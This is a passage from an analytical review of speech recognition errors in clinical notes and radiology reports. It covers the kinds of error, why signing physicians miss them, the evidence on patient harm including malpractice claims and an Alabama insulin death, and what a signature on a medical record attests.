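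| Form | Dictated → written | Draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "CHADS2 VASC score 4" → "score" | 2,829 (34.7%) | 174 (37.7%) | 133 (40.5%) |
| Insertion | "distal biliary obstruction" → "no distal biliary obstruction" | 2,200 (27.0%) | 99 (21.5%) | 81 (24.7%) |
| Substitution: unclear enunciation | "to find a homeopathic provider" → "defined homeopathic provider" | 1,489 (18.2%) | 99 (21.5%) | 58 (17.7%) |
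| Substitution: homophone | "serial" → "cereal" | 28 (0.3%) | 2 (0.4%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Substitution: nonsense | "follow up in 3 to 5 d" → "neck veins are evaluated" | 574 (7.0%) | 31 (6.7%) | 12 (3.7%) |
| Substitution: other | "mental status worsened" → "mental status worsens" | 391 (4.8%) | 39 (8.5%) | 28 (8.5%) |
| Number | "17-year-old" → "70-year-old" | 214 (2.6%) | 12 (2.6%) | 10 (3.0%) |
| Punctuation | "at discharge she had" → "at discharge. She had" | 436 (5.3%) | 5 (1.1%) | 5 (1.5%) |

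The "other" substitutions are wrong prefixes, wrong endings, misspellings and words missing from the software's dictionary. The signed notes had 7% as many of these errors as the drafts, compared with 4% for errors of all kinds. A wrong prefix or ending changes only part of a word, which may make it easy to overlook. But transcriptionists also added misspellings, so the 7% overstates the share of the software's errors that survived.

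Every form of error became much rarer. Stray punctuation almost disappeared, and nonsense fell to about a fiftieth of its original count. Missing words fell by 95%, slightly less than errors overall, so their share of the total rose.

### The content of the errors

| Content | Dictated → written | Draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | "otherwise forget" → "otherwise for gas that" | 6,873 | 337 | 243 |
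| Medication | "lamotrigine therapy" → "layman will try therapy" | 186 | 15 | 6 |
| Diagnosis | "Dengue" → "DKA" | 175 | 21 | 18 |
| Procedure | "released on the leading edge" → "released operating edge" | 180 | 19 | 12 |
| Symptom | "very mild arthralgias" → "very also arthralgias" | 108 | 13 | 10 |
| Laboratory test | "TSH of 26.7" → "TSH of 22nd 6.7" | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical examination | "T 36.7 degrees" → "T3-T7 disease" | 45 | 15 | 15 |
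| Imaging test | "on CT imaging" → "on imaging" | 34 | 3 | 3 |
| Other clinical information | a surgeon's name → "Stathis stairs" | 494 | 35 | 18 |

Some of these mistakes are obvious, but a mix-up between "DKA" and dengue is harder to spot because both are real diagnoses. DKA is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and dengue is a tropical infection.

Errors in clinical information (every row below the first) fell from 1,288 to 124 after the transcriptionists' editing, but their share of all errors rose from 15.8% to 26.9%. Transcriptionists removed 90% of the clinical errors and 95% of the ordinary English ones, so a clinical error was about twice as likely to get past them. Physicians then removed similar shares of both, 31% of the clinical errors and 28% of the others. That left 85 clinical errors, or 25.9% of those remaining.

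A signed note had about one fifteenth as many clinical errors as its draft, so the rising share of clinical errors doesn't mean that editing made the notes more dangerous. It does make finding one more error more valuable, since roughly one in four of those left involves clinical information.

Medication errors were the most common specific clinical category in the drafts, with only six more than procedure errors. In the signed notes, diagnosis errors were the most common. Physicians corrected 9 of the 15 medication errors that reached them but only 3 of the 21 diagnosis errors. They seem to have checked drugs with particular care even in discharge summaries, where medication errors fell from 14 to 6 while most other errors remained. Physicians may compare the drug list with the take-home orders, but the counts are too small to show that they do so routinely.

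Physicians removed none of the 15 physical examination errors during their review. Fourteen of the errors were in discharge summaries, so they may have come from one or two badly garbled examinations.

Errors classed as "ordinary English" can still be harmful. The category includes dates and stop words, which are short common words such as "the", "in" and "no". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping may have hidden how often errors affected negations and pronouns. Negation errors were among those that physicians left uncorrected in the Boston simulation.

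### Why missing words are hard to see

Unless the omission breaks the sentence, a missing word is harder to notice than a wrong one, which may look odd. In one draft, a patient's allergies to furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye became "Allergies: Yellow dye". The entry looks complete, so a reader who didn't know the patient would have no reason to suspect that three drugs were missing.

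Someone listening to the recording can hear words that are missing from the text. Transcriptionists, who had the recording, removed 94% of deletions and 93% of errors attributed to enunciation. Physicians, who normally worked from the text, removed 24% of deletions and 41% of enunciation errors.

Part of that second gap arises because enunciation errors were relatively common in office notes, which physicians corrected more thoroughly. Physicians removed 59% of deletions and 74% of enunciation errors in office notes, 15% and 17% in discharge summaries, and 10% and 24% in operative notes. They removed enunciation errors more often in all three note types, but the average gap within types is smaller, at about ten percentage points, and could be due to chance.

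Physicians removed even fewer of the added words, 18%, many of which were probably trivial.

### Types of error in emergency notes and radiology reports

Missing words make up a much smaller share of the errors in other audits. Some of those audits counted only errors that could mislead a reader, as the second column shows.

| Documents | Errors sorted | Missing word | Added word | Wrong word | Nonsense | Source |
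|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed notes | 328, all errors | 41% | 25% | 27% | 4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Emergency notes | 128, all errors | 18% | 12% | 59% | 11% | Goss's team |
| CT reports, Michigan | 96, significant only | 17% | Not reported | 32% | 20% | AuntMinnie |
| Breast imaging reports, Toronto | 85, major only | 12% | 21% | 29% | 7% | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Radiology reports, Philadelphia | 239, all errors | 47% with added words | 47% with missing words | 21% | 11% | AuntMinnie |

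The emergency notes and Zhou's signed notes are the fairest to compare because both audits also counted trivial errors. Goss's two readers, who probably worked without recordings, found 23 missing words among 128 errors in the emergency notes. If missing words had made up 41% of the errors, as in Zhou's notes, the readers would have overlooked nearly 50 of them. The systems and settings also differed, so this number is only a guess.

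Goss's team attributed 69 of the 128 errors (54%) to enunciation. The rest were 23 deletions, 15 added words, 14 nonsense errors, six homophones and one misspelling. The 54% is weak evidence about how clearly emergency physicians speak, because a reader without the recording can guess that "pulling of secretions" stands for "pooling" but can't tell whether the speaker or the software caused the mistake. Zhou's annotators, who could listen to the recordings, attributed 18% of the errors in signed notes to enunciation.

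In Michigan, Quint's team found 96 significant errors, including 31 wrong words, 19 nonsense phrases and 16 missing words. The other 30 belonged to smaller categories, such as wrong dates, wrong image numbers, left-right mix-ups and faulty template text. Of the 96 errors, 63 were in the findings section, which describes the scan, and 18 were in the impression, where the radiologist states the conclusion.

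Basma's team in Toronto used finer categories. The 85 major errors in speech recognition (SR) reports comprised:

- 22 word substitutions and three other wrong words
- 18 added words
- 11 punctuation errors
- 10 omitted words and three incomplete phrases
- six nonsense phrases
- four wrong verb tenses, three wrong plurals and one misspelling
- two measurements in the wrong unit
- two cases of a missing or added "no"

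Transcribed reports had only 14 major errors, half of them word substitutions. None involved a unit or the word "no", but this is weak evidence that transcription prevents such errors. Even at the speech recognition rate, 14 errors would probably have included no more than one of either kind.

In the Philadelphia study, 47% of errors (113) were missing or extra words that left the meaning intact. Another 2.9% were wrong dictation dates.

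At the Mayo Clinic, Ringler and colleagues sorted 20,759 reports containing errors by the worst error in each. They classed 3,992 as material, 10,151 as having a spelling error and the remaining 6,616 as having an added or missing word. They had no category for a harmless wrong word, so a proofreader who found "cereal" in place of "serial" may have recorded a spelling error. If so, the spelling count includes some speech recognition errors, which would weaken the team's inference that many radiologists prefer typing.

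### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Some of the worst errors change one short word or part of a word. In one draft in Zhou's study, "inadequate" became "adequate" in the phrase "Inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia". A reader would conclude that the tests had been good enough to rule out neoplasia (abnormal growth, including cancer). KevinMD lists a similar error in a signed emergency note, which described a heartbeat as "regular regular" when the physician had probably said that it was irregular. The repetition looks odd, but a hurried reader would still think the heartbeat was regular.

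A missing "no" is even harder to notice. In Cape Town, du Toit and colleagues warn of a report with "intracranial haemorrhage" (bleeding inside the skull) instead of "no intracranial haemorrhage". The software there could also replace a similar-sounding word with "no", as in a report on the position of a breathing tube that had "appears no" instead of "appears low".

None of these audits gives a reliable rate for lost or added negations. Basma's two cases came from 308 SR reports, or about 0.6%. Zhou's categories include negations among the stop words. Auditors who read only the text would also miss most negation errors.

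Numbers can be just as hard to check. "Seventeen" and "seventy" sound alike, and either could be a patient's age. Other wrong numbers are impossible, such as an emergency patient's temperature of 12.9, presumably meant to be 102.9 degrees Fahrenheit. A reader would spot that mistake and could probably guess the correct value. In Zhou's study, 10 of the 12 number errors that reached physicians remained after signing.

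A wrong unit can distort a measurement more than most wrong numbers do, because writing centimetres for millimetres makes a lesion seem ten times as long. Basma's team found two unit errors. Quint's team also had a category for them, but AuntMinnie does not give the count.

### Left and right

Unlike the other errors, most laterality errors, in which a report names the wrong side of the body, don't seem to come from speech recognition. Luetmer and colleagues (2013) searched several years of radiology reports at one institution for laterality errors that someone had later corrected. They found such errors in 0.055% of reports, or about one in 1,800, with no difference between reports made with and without speech recognition. "Left" and "right" sound very different, so the software is unlikely to confuse them. If the radiologist says the wrong side, an accurate transcript will repeat the mistake.

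Atiku and colleagues list left/right confusion among the most common speech recognition mistakes in radiology, but Luetmer's comparison does not support attributing these errors to the software.

The 0.055% figure is a minimum because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and corrected. In an earlier study, Sangwaiya and colleagues found 88 reports with a corrected left-right error. They then searched one month of signed reports and found 36 more that nobody had corrected.

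Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, had a radiologist read 10,000 X-ray reports from three hospital branches in Taiwan and compare them with the doctors' orders. The radiologist found a clear error of side in 120 reports (1.2%), about 22 times Luetmer's rate. Every order in the sample named a side, and most of the reports combined several examinations, so a whole department's rate would probably be lower. Even so, the rate was 0.57% among reports that did not combine examinations. The radiologists typed these reports freely, which is further evidence that people confuse left and right even without dictation software.

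Experience does not prevent left-right errors. According to Applied Radiology's *Reducing lateral discrepancies in radiology reports*, all 14 radiologists in one chest imaging division had made them, mostly in complex reports that described many lesions on both sides.

### What a second radiologist changes

Audits of signed reports miss errors that were corrected before signing. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) examined such errors at University Hospital Basel in Switzerland in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*. Trainees there dictated reports in German, discussed the case with a specialist and sent a corrected version to a staff radiologist, who edited and signed it. The team used software to compare the last two versions of 78,625 reports from September 2017 to December 2018.

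Staff radiologists added or deleted an average of 4.1 words in reports that averaged 131 words. The four words they changed most often were "keine" (no or none), "eine" (one), "rechts" (right) and "links" (left). Each was changed about once in every 9 to 14 reports. These four words accounted for up to 9.7% of the changes in a report section, although the reports contained 19,746 distinct words.

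If the software drops the "k" from the German phrase "keine Blutung" (no bleeding), it becomes "eine Blutung" (a bleed). Vosshenrich and colleagues think that many of the changes to "eine" and "keine" corrected such mistakes, and that many changes to "left" and "right" were made because trainees had confused the two sides.

But a changed word is not necessarily a corrected error, as the team acknowledges. A staff radiologist who adds "no fracture" to a German report adds the word "keine" ("no"), and ordinary rewording will often add or remove "eine" ("a").

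The published counts put a rough limit on how many of these edits could have corrected a wrong side. Correcting "left" to "right" takes one deletion and one addition. Staff radiologists added the two words about 6,360 times but deleted them only about 5,120 times, so at least 1,200 of the additions must have been new text. The remaining changes could be corrected sides, findings that the staff radiologist added or removed, or a mixture.

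Vosshenrich and colleagues point out that these changes were over 100 times as common as errors of side in finished reports, and credit the second reading for the difference. But the ratio compares every added or deleted "left" or "right" with confirmed mistakes in signed reports, and Luetmer's count of those mistakes was too low, so the ratio can't show what share of errors the second reading catches. The study is better evidence of where a second reader intervenes. Staff radiologists could look at the images, so they could correct a wrong side or a missing "no" even when the sentence read well.

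### Nonsense that any reader would notice

Every audit that counted nonsensical phrases found some in signed records. Du Toit and colleagues quote "anterior and posterior in the osseous artery" and the unfinished sentence "Calcified haematoma in the right frontal lobe consistent with." The second is technically a deletion error, but it is just as visible.

Those sentences, like the blanks that physicians left unfilled, probably survived because nobody read them before signing, or because someone read them too quickly to take them in. Du Toit and colleagues are too harsh in treating every error, major or trivial, as evidence of cursory editing, since a careful reader can miss a missing allergy or a changed age when the text still makes sense. A surviving nonsense phrase is much stronger evidence, but only about the passage that contains it.

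In Zhou's counts, physicians reduced the nonsense errors from 31 to 12, a 61% drop and a far larger one than for errors in general. Some of the drop may come from deleted passages, but many physicians evidently did read and correct their notes. This contradicts a surgeon's claim on KevinMD that no one proofreads dictated notes before signing them.

Later readers do not necessarily get the errors corrected either. Goss's team examined its emergency notes years after physicians had signed them, and Knudson points out that the errors were still there after any review by other clinicians who used the notes.

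## Why do signers miss the errors?

Suppose three physicians each sign a note containing the sentence "There is no facial Miami." The first never read it. The second read it but saw "hypomimia", the word she remembered dictating. The third noticed "Miami" but left it uncorrected because he decided that any colleague would work out the meaning. An auditor would count the same error in all three notes. More time might help the first and third physicians, but the second could reread the sentence and still see the word she expected.

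Audits examine finished text, so most of the evidence about what went wrong is indirect.

### Notes that nobody read

Some clinicians state in a note that they haven't read it. The patient safety newsletter *More on Speech Recognition Software Errors* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2018) complains that notes marked "dictated but not read" still appear in electronic records, presumably because clinicians want them available sooner. The newsletter does not estimate how common these notes are.

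Physicians may also miss errors because they sign before reading the whole note. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the shortest time between a transcriptionist returning a note and the physician signing it was zero minutes. The median dictation was 446 words, which would take almost two minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. A physician who signed within a minute could have read only a short note in full. The paper does not give the length of the note signed fastest or say how often physicians signed that quickly, so it shows only that very fast signing happened.

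Nonsense phrases and unfilled blanks in signed notes also suggest that some physicians signed without reading the text, although a physician may see a blank and leave it. Errors cluster in certain notes, as they would if some signers were careful and others careless. But physicians changed the style of 71 of Zhou's 217 notes, so they must have read at least part of those.

Zhou and colleagues write that clinicians "often only superficially review their notes before signing them". They cite the audit of emergency notes, which counted errors in finished text but did not measure how long anyone spent reading.

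In the project that Zhou led, researchers filmed 15 Boston physicians dictating real notes in sessions of one to four hours. They divided the time into speaking, editing mistakes, typing, navigating with the mouse, and thinking. "Thinking" included both re-reading earlier sections and preparing what to say next, so the researchers could not tell from these categories how long the physicians spent checking their text. When the researchers asked what share of their documentation time they spent correcting errors, eight physicians said 1% to 10% and four said 11% to 25%.

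### Errors that careful readers miss

The ten physicians in the Boston simulation corrected 37 of the software's 63 errors, so they were clearly reading at least some of the text. Zhou reports that they corrected all eight errors involving medical terms, such as diagnoses or drug names, which means they corrected only 29 of the other 55 (53%). If every error had been equally easy to catch, they would have caught all eight medical errors by chance only about once in 100 times.

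One explanation is that physicians read for medical content and pass over small words. A wrong drug name stands out to a reader thinking about treatment, whereas "a" in place of "the" hardly affects the meaning. Some of the physicians may also have seen a wrong article and not bothered to fix it. But the uncorrected errors included negations, and the physicians probably did not see those, because they would be unlikely to leave a wrong "no" knowingly, even in a note about a fictional patient.

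The preference for medical terms almost disappeared in Zhou's real notes, probably because transcriptionists had already fixed the most conspicuous medical errors.

The usual explanation for overlooking a missing word is that the writer expects it to be there. Patient Safety Solutions describes showing audiences medical orders and chart notes with obvious omissions, which people fill in without noticing ("of course they meant milligrams"). According to the newsletter, physicians do the same with their own reports. This is plausible, since someone who remembers dictating "no fracture" can supply the "no" while reading. But the demonstration has no published counts, and the audience had not written the orders. It shows that readers use general knowledge to fill gaps in other people's text. It does not test whether writers are worse at checking their own work.

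Zhou's two annotators each overlooked errors that the other marked, even though they had not dictated the notes, had a reference transcript, and were looking for errors. Readers can therefore miss errors even when they didn't dictate the note and have no patients waiting. Both conditions could still make readers miss more, but measuring how many more would require the dictating physicians and people who had not dictated the notes to proofread the same ones.

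Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. In visual search experiments, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Many of the notes in Zhou's study reached the physician with no errors, and someone who has just checked several clean notes has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Rarity could therefore have lowered the share of errors that physicians removed, but the errors that transcriptionists had left could also have been harder to spot. If rarity matters, a better speech recognition engine would leave fewer errors in the draft, but physicians would be less likely to catch each one.

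### Errors left on purpose

No audit has asked signers which errors they saw and decided to leave. The best indirect evidence that they leave some deliberately is that physicians in Zhou's study removed a larger share of the clinically significant errors than of all errors, but they may not have seen the trivial ones.

Leaving a trivial error can be reasonable, since fixing a stray "the" takes a few seconds and does nothing for the patient. When Zhou's team surveyed clinicians at the two health systems, 69.0% estimated that no more than a quarter of errors were clinically significant. They were right, as the share in the audit was about 6%. But a physician who assumes that all the remaining errors in a document are harmless has less reason to look for the few that aren't.

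### What clinicians believe about their error rates

Leslie Quint's team asked all 106 faculty radiologists at the University of Michigan, during an audit of chest cancer reports there, to estimate what percentage of the department's final reports contained errors that could confuse or mislead a reader. According to AuntMinnie, 88 replied. Thirty-five put the figure at 5% or less, 20 at 5% to 10%, 20 at 10% to 20%, and eight at 20% to 30%. So 55 of the 88 thought the rate was no higher than 10%, but the audit found such errors in 22% of reports.

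The comparison is not quite fair to the radiologists, because they were asked about all of the department's reports, while the audit covered only long CT reports, which tend to contain more errors. A rough correction is to assume that the error rate for CT reports at Michigan was 3.4 times the rate for X-ray reports, as it was at the Mayo Clinic. The rates would then have been about 7% for X-rays and 23% for CT and similar scans, and the overall rate would have been as low as 10% only if X-rays made up about four fifths of all reports. Most of the radiologists probably did underestimate the rate, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

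They were more confident about their own reports. Of those who replied, 56% put their personal error rate below 5%, and another 23% put it below 10%. Du Toit and colleagues cite this survey as showing that radiologists underestimate their own rates, although Quint's sample was too small to compare each radiologist's estimate with their audit result. As a group, though, the estimates are hard to reconcile with the audit. If those 79% were right, and everyone wrote the same number of reports, the remaining radiologists would have needed errors in about 80% of their reports for the average to reach 22%. Reports outside the cancer conferences may have been easier, but many of the 79% must still have been too optimistic.

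The clinicians in the survey by Zhou's team, which Foster Goss and colleagues published in 2019, do not appear to have been so far off about how many errors their documents contained. The team invited 1,731 users of speech recognition and analysed 245 responses. Zhou reports that 43.7% of respondents saw five or fewer errors per document and 7.3% saw more than 20. These counts are low compared with the 37.6 errors in the average back-end draft from the same health systems, but the survey left out people who used only back-end dictation. In the front-end simulation, the software made only about three errors per note, so "five or fewer" would have been the correct answer there.

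The filmed physicians also gave sensible estimates of how often the software got words wrong. Ten of the 15 gave an estimate, and eight of them chose 1% to 10%, a range that includes the 7.4 errors per 100 words in the back-end drafts.

These surveys asked about different things. Goss's respondents described errors they had seen, most of which they presumably corrected. Quint's radiologists estimated errors in finished reports, which they had either overlooked or never looked for. A clinician can accurately judge how often the software makes errors and still badly underestimate how many remain after signing.

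Physicians' memories of the errors may be skewed in a similar way. After the simulation, Zhou's team asked the ten physicians which types of error were most common. Eight mentioned names, six mentioned medication names, and only four mentioned pronouns. In the screen recordings, the most common errors involved short words such as pronouns and articles (20 of 63), followed by ordinary English words (16). Only six involved medical terms and abbreviations, so the eight corrected medical errors must come from a broader category. A physician is more likely to remember a drug name she stopped to correct than a missing "the", which she may not have noticed. The physicians may also have been thinking of their everyday notes, in which names could come up more often than in fictional ones.

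Colleagues could correct these impressions by reporting the errors they find, but they often don't. According to AuntMinnie's *Audit of radiology report errors stimulates change*, clinicians rarely commented on the quality of reports from the Melbourne department in Chang's study. The department discovered its problem when its radiologists noticed errors in patients' earlier reports, which they opened before dictating new ones. In Cork, AuntMinnieEurope reports, both radiologists and oncologists were finding obvious errors before the department investigated.

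Quint told AuntMinnie that a lack of awareness "probably contributes to the high error rate". That is reasonable, because a radiologist who believes that 3% of her reports contain an error has little incentive to re-read all of them. But Quint's survey did not test whether the radiologists who estimated their error rates most accurately made the fewest errors, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

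### Does it help to wait before reviewing?

Several writers say that physicians are more likely to overlook an error while the dictation is fresh in their minds, which Du Toit and colleagues call the "recency" phenomenon. These writers recommend that physicians check a report 6 to 24 hours after dictating it.

The advice to wait before reviewing a report is repeated more often than it is tested. In a passage quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Basma and colleagues write only that "it has been suggested" that a delay may help. Patient Safety Solutions traces the suggestion to Quint's 2008 paper, but AuntMinnie's detailed account of that study mentions no comparison of early and late review. To support their point about recency, du Toit and colleagues cite a conference poster whose title concerns the effect of individual feedback on radiologists. The recommended delay of 6 to 24 hours therefore appears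 to be an informed guess.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the median wait before signature was about 23 hours, yet many signed notes still had errors. Waiting a day therefore does not ensure that a physician catches every error, though it may help somewhat. Comparing notes signed early with notes signed late could mislead, because physicians who sign late may be busier or less careful than those who sign promptly.

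The comparisons between speech recognition (SR) and transcription have a related problem. Radiologists usually received transcribed reports hours or days after dictating them, but they could correct and sign SR reports at once. Basma's team suggests that checking reports so soon after dictation could explain some of the extra errors in SR reports. If so, part of the advantage credited to transcriptionists came from the delay. The delay cannot explain much of the improvement in Zhou's notes, because nearly all the corrections were made before the physicians opened the text.

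The Seattle study of delayed editing, *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes*, does not test the advice either, because it did not count the remaining errors. But physicians who review a note later may not spend that time only on proofreading if they still have to finish writing it. In the Seattle study, physicians put 58% of the words they added in longer edits into the assessment and plan.

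Delay may also make some errors harder to catch. As a physician's memory of the dictation fades, she may become more likely to notice "facial Miami", because she now reads what is on the screen. But if the software wrote "nine weeks" for "five weeks", she may be able to catch the error only by remembering that she said "five". Waiting should therefore help more with errors that look wrong on the page than with those that leave a plausible sentence, which are often more dangerous.

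At Cork, a six-hour pause before review would more than double the average wait for an inpatient's report. If the department released the unsigned report in the meantime, other clinicians might act on an error before the radiologist corrected it.

A fair test would randomly assign reports to immediate or next-day review and compare the signed reports from both groups with the audio. None of the papers that repeat the advice about when to review describes such a trial.

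### Workload and incentives

The clearest evidence on workload comes from the audit in Aberdeen, which found that errors were significantly more likely when radiologists had heavy workloads, according to AuntMinnie. Patient Safety Solutions adds that errors were more common in busy areas with a lot of background noise. Noise makes it harder for the software to recognise speech, so a busy reporting room could produce worse drafts as well as worse checking. An audit of signed reports cannot separate these effects, so it does not show that busy radiologists proofread less carefully.

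Most other statements about time pressure are opinions. Patient Safety Solutions calls time pressure the "number one contributory factor" but offers no data. Basma's team thinks radiologists under pressure to report faster may edit superficially if they don't know how common errors are. Du Toit and colleagues list carelessness, time pressure and "ill-conceived incentives", such as rewarding speed over accuracy, as possible causes, but they did not measure any of these. Neither team compared radiologists under different targets or pay schemes.

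In Diagnostic Imaging's column *How rigorous is your self editing of radiology reports*, a radiologist describes reading more than 100 studies in a workday while looking more at the images than at the dictation screen. The writer wonders, "What kind of drivel am I electronically signing my name to?" In the past, radiologists reviewed reports in batches after transcriptionists had typed them. The reports from Basel averaged 131 words, so reading 100 reports of that length once, at 240 words a minute, would take about 55 minutes a day, plus time for corrections.

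Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between the length of a signed note and its error rate. If physicians hurried or tired while checking long documents, longer notes should have had more errors per word. This is only weak evidence against time pressure, because transcriptionists had already removed most of the errors. The correlation also doesn't measure fatigue over a whole shift, which may depend more on the number of notes than on their length.

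A before-and-after study gives some support to the idea that signers' effort matters. Radiology Business' *Can mandatory peer review or new VR software improve the quality of radiology reports?* describes a department that made peer review of reports compulsory and, nine months later, upgraded its dictation software. Report quality improved during those nine months. The share of reports rated "good" was 91.5% before the upgrade and 90.3% seven months after it. Radiologists may have taken more care because they knew a colleague might read the report, but the department had no comparison group, so quality could have improved for other reasons.

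## What harm do the errors do, and who is responsible?

The audits judged whether an error could affect a patient's care, not whether it had. There is far less evidence about what happened to patients afterwards, and much of it comes from lawsuits.

### From a wrong word to an injury

One of Zhou's signed notes lost the "PRN" (as needed) from an order for 5 mg of oxycodone every four hours. Read literally, the order means six doses a day, or 30 mg, whether or not the patient is in pain. For the error to harm her, another clinician would have to read that line, believe it and act on it, perhaps by copying it into a new order, without being corrected by the original prescription, the pharmacist or the patient saying that she feels fine. The extra doses would then have to do some damage. Zhou and colleagues do not report that any of this happened.

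Suppose 7.8% of 10,000 signed notes, or 780, contain a clinically significant error, as in Zhou's sample. Suppose also, using invented figures, that another clinician reads the faulty passage in a tenth of those notes, believes it in half of those cases, finds nothing to contradict it in a fifth of those, and acts on it harmfully in a tenth of those. The 780 notes would then lead to about 0.8 injuries. At that rate, an audit of 217 notes would almost certainly find no injuries, while a hospital system that signed a million notes a year would injure about 78 patients. The audits therefore cannot show that harm is rare enough to ignore.

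Zhou's team followed up one group of errors, the unfilled blanks in 16 signed notes, and found no sign that the omissions had carried over into later records. The sample is too small to rule out carry-over. Even if 17% of such blanks carried over, a sample of 16 would include no cases of it about one time in 20. Only three of the missing words were clinically significant, and even if 60% of such omissions carried over, a sample of three would include no cases about one time in 16.

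Blanks are also among the errors least likely to spread, because a later reader can see that something is missing. A wrong drug name, such as "Verapamil" in place of "Rapamune", would be much easier to copy without noticing. The Joint Commission's *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk*, a 2022 update of its 2015 safety bulletin, states that errors in the record are "often propagated" but gives no rate.

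### Malpractice claims

Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018) made the main attempt to count actual harm, in *Medical Malpractice Trends*. They looked for SR errors in closed malpractice claims, meaning claims that have ended, whether or not the patient received money. One of the team worked for CRICO, a malpractice insurer in Boston whose foundation funded the study.

Relias Media's *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks* reports that the team analysed 51,000 claims "from 2014" and found nine in which wrongly transcribed dictations had led to patient harm. The article does not name the database or describe the nine injuries. Zhou, a co-author, told Relias Media that speech recognition had contributed to the cases "rather than directly causing the patient harm".

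The researchers also found that such cases had become more common over time. Claims from a single year could hardly show this, so 2014 may be when the period began. Either way, nine cases are too few to establish a trend. Clinicians were also using SR more each year, which could raise the number of cases without making any one note more dangerous.

Nine in 51,000 claims is about one in 5,700. This rate doesn't measure the risk from a dictated note, because many of the 51,000 claims presumably had nothing to do with dictation. It probably also understates the harm, because many injured patients never make a claim, and somebody has to discover a transcription error before it can appear in one. If the software dropped a "no" and nobody kept the recording, the mistake would look like the physician's own.

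Some of the errors attributed to SR may instead have come from careless charting, which played a part in other claims the team examined. Topaz told Relias Media that they "couldn't be certain" how far the SR errors were related to careless documentation. A claims file may show that a note was wrong but not how the error arose. The study therefore supports the view that SR errors have contributed to injuries, but it gives no usable estimate of how often.

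The Joint Commission's bulletin cites the same paper for a different finding, that notes made with SR contained four times as many errors as other notes. A count of nine malpractice claims could hardly produce that ratio, so the citation is probably a mix-up with the experiment by Hodgson and colleagues, in which clinicians made 4.3 times as many errors with SR as with a keyboard.

### Individual cases

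Relias Media describes a 25-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with an infected arm. The physician dictated that she had missed her "period", and the software processed the word as a command to insert a full stop. She returned the next day with a worse infection and was prescribed an antibiotic that is contraindicated in pregnancy. The article does not report whether she was pregnant, whether the drug harmed her, or whether the second prescriber had relied on the first note, so it does not establish that the error led to injury.

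The article's other example, in which "inadequate evaluation" became "adequate evaluation", is less useful. Zhou and colleagues list the same error, but only in a draft produced by the speech recognition software, so if this is the same case, someone may have corrected it before the physician signed the note.

A patient who reads her own record may believe an error that a clinician would recognise. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why Radiologists Should Review Reports Carefully*, a radiologist describes a patient, Mrs. Anderson, whose finalised ultrasound report contained a dictation mistake. A nurse practitioner had to explain to her that the rest of the report was accurate and that the radiologist would correct the mistake. The radiologist came away with a better sense of how an incorrect report can affect a patient, and argues that patients can't be expected to recognise a proofreading error.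 A patient's distress over such an error would seldom appear in a malpractice database.

Lists of alarming errors are weaker evidence than these cases. The Joint Commission's *Transcription translates to patient risk* (2015), the original version of the bulletin, lists errors that changed 40 mg of Lasix to 400 mg and "age" to "AIDS". It takes its examples from a guide to quality in healthcare documentation and labels them "Dictated" and "Transcribed". The 2022 version keeps the Lasix example but changes the labels to "Spoken" and "Captured", so the error looks more like the software's. Neither version reports what happened to the patients.

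### The Alabama insulin verdict

The best-known death in this literature followed a human transcription error, although writers often cite it as a speech recognition case. In March 2008, Thomas Hospital in Fairhope, Alabama, discharged Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, after treating a blocked dialysis port. Her physician dictated a discharge summary by telephone. Rubin, Russell and Cohn (2013) explain in *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* that a US company passed the dictation to two subcontractors in India, whose workers wrote 80 units of the insulin Levemir instead of 8.

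How the wrong dose reached the patient matters more here than who typed it. A nurse had to prepare admission orders for a rehabilitation facility, but the original medication forms were away being scanned. She copied the dose from the unsigned summary, which the physician had not reviewed, onto an order form that already carried his signature. The order looked valid to the facility's staff, and neither they nor the nurse questioned the dose. Juno went into cardiopulmonary arrest and died eight days later.

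A document that nobody had checked therefore carried the authority of a signature. The correct dose existed elsewhere in the hospital, but nobody could get to it in time to correct the wrong one.

In December 2012 a jury found the hospital and the transcription companies negligent and awarded the family $140 million. Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards* reports that this was twice what the family's lawyer had recommended. The hospital called the verdict excessive, according to AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012). Rubin and colleagues do not list the physician among the defendants. PR Newswire's *Jury Holds Hospital & Transcription Company Responsible for Fatal Medication Error* (2012), a press release that gives the family's side, says he didn't know the hospital had outsourced his dictation.

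The Joint Commission describes the case as related to speech recognition technology. In its 2015 version, the Commission says the summary was sent abroad "for transcription". In the 2022 version, it says the summary was sent "for editing" and presents the case as an example of back-end speech recognition. Rubin and colleagues describe the trial evidence in some detail but do not mention speech recognition. The death should not be counted as one caused by speech recognition.

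### What the signature attests

US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must follow a federal rule on medical records, *42 CFR 482.24* (eCFR). Each entry must be readable, complete, dated, and timed, and the person responsible for the service must authenticate it on paper or electronically. The rule's sentence on authentication does not mention reading the entry or checking its accuracy.

The accuracy requirement comes from guidance to inspectors by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces the rule. CMS's *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) requires hospitals to have each author take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs "and that the entry is accurate". Under the same guidance, a physician can't authenticate a note she is unable to review, for instance because nobody has transcribed it yet, and a hospital can't treat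 her failure to object within a set time as a signature.

A physician can still pass inspection without reading the entry. The inspection steps in the guidance cover whether entries are legible and complete, who signed them, and whether the signature came after the entry was created. The steps don't include comparing a note with its recording or finding out how long the author had it open. An unfilled blank might fail the completeness check, but "Verapamil" would pass all the checks. The federal rule for home health agencies is more explicit, requiring in the eCFR text the signature of an author "who has reviewed and approved the entry".

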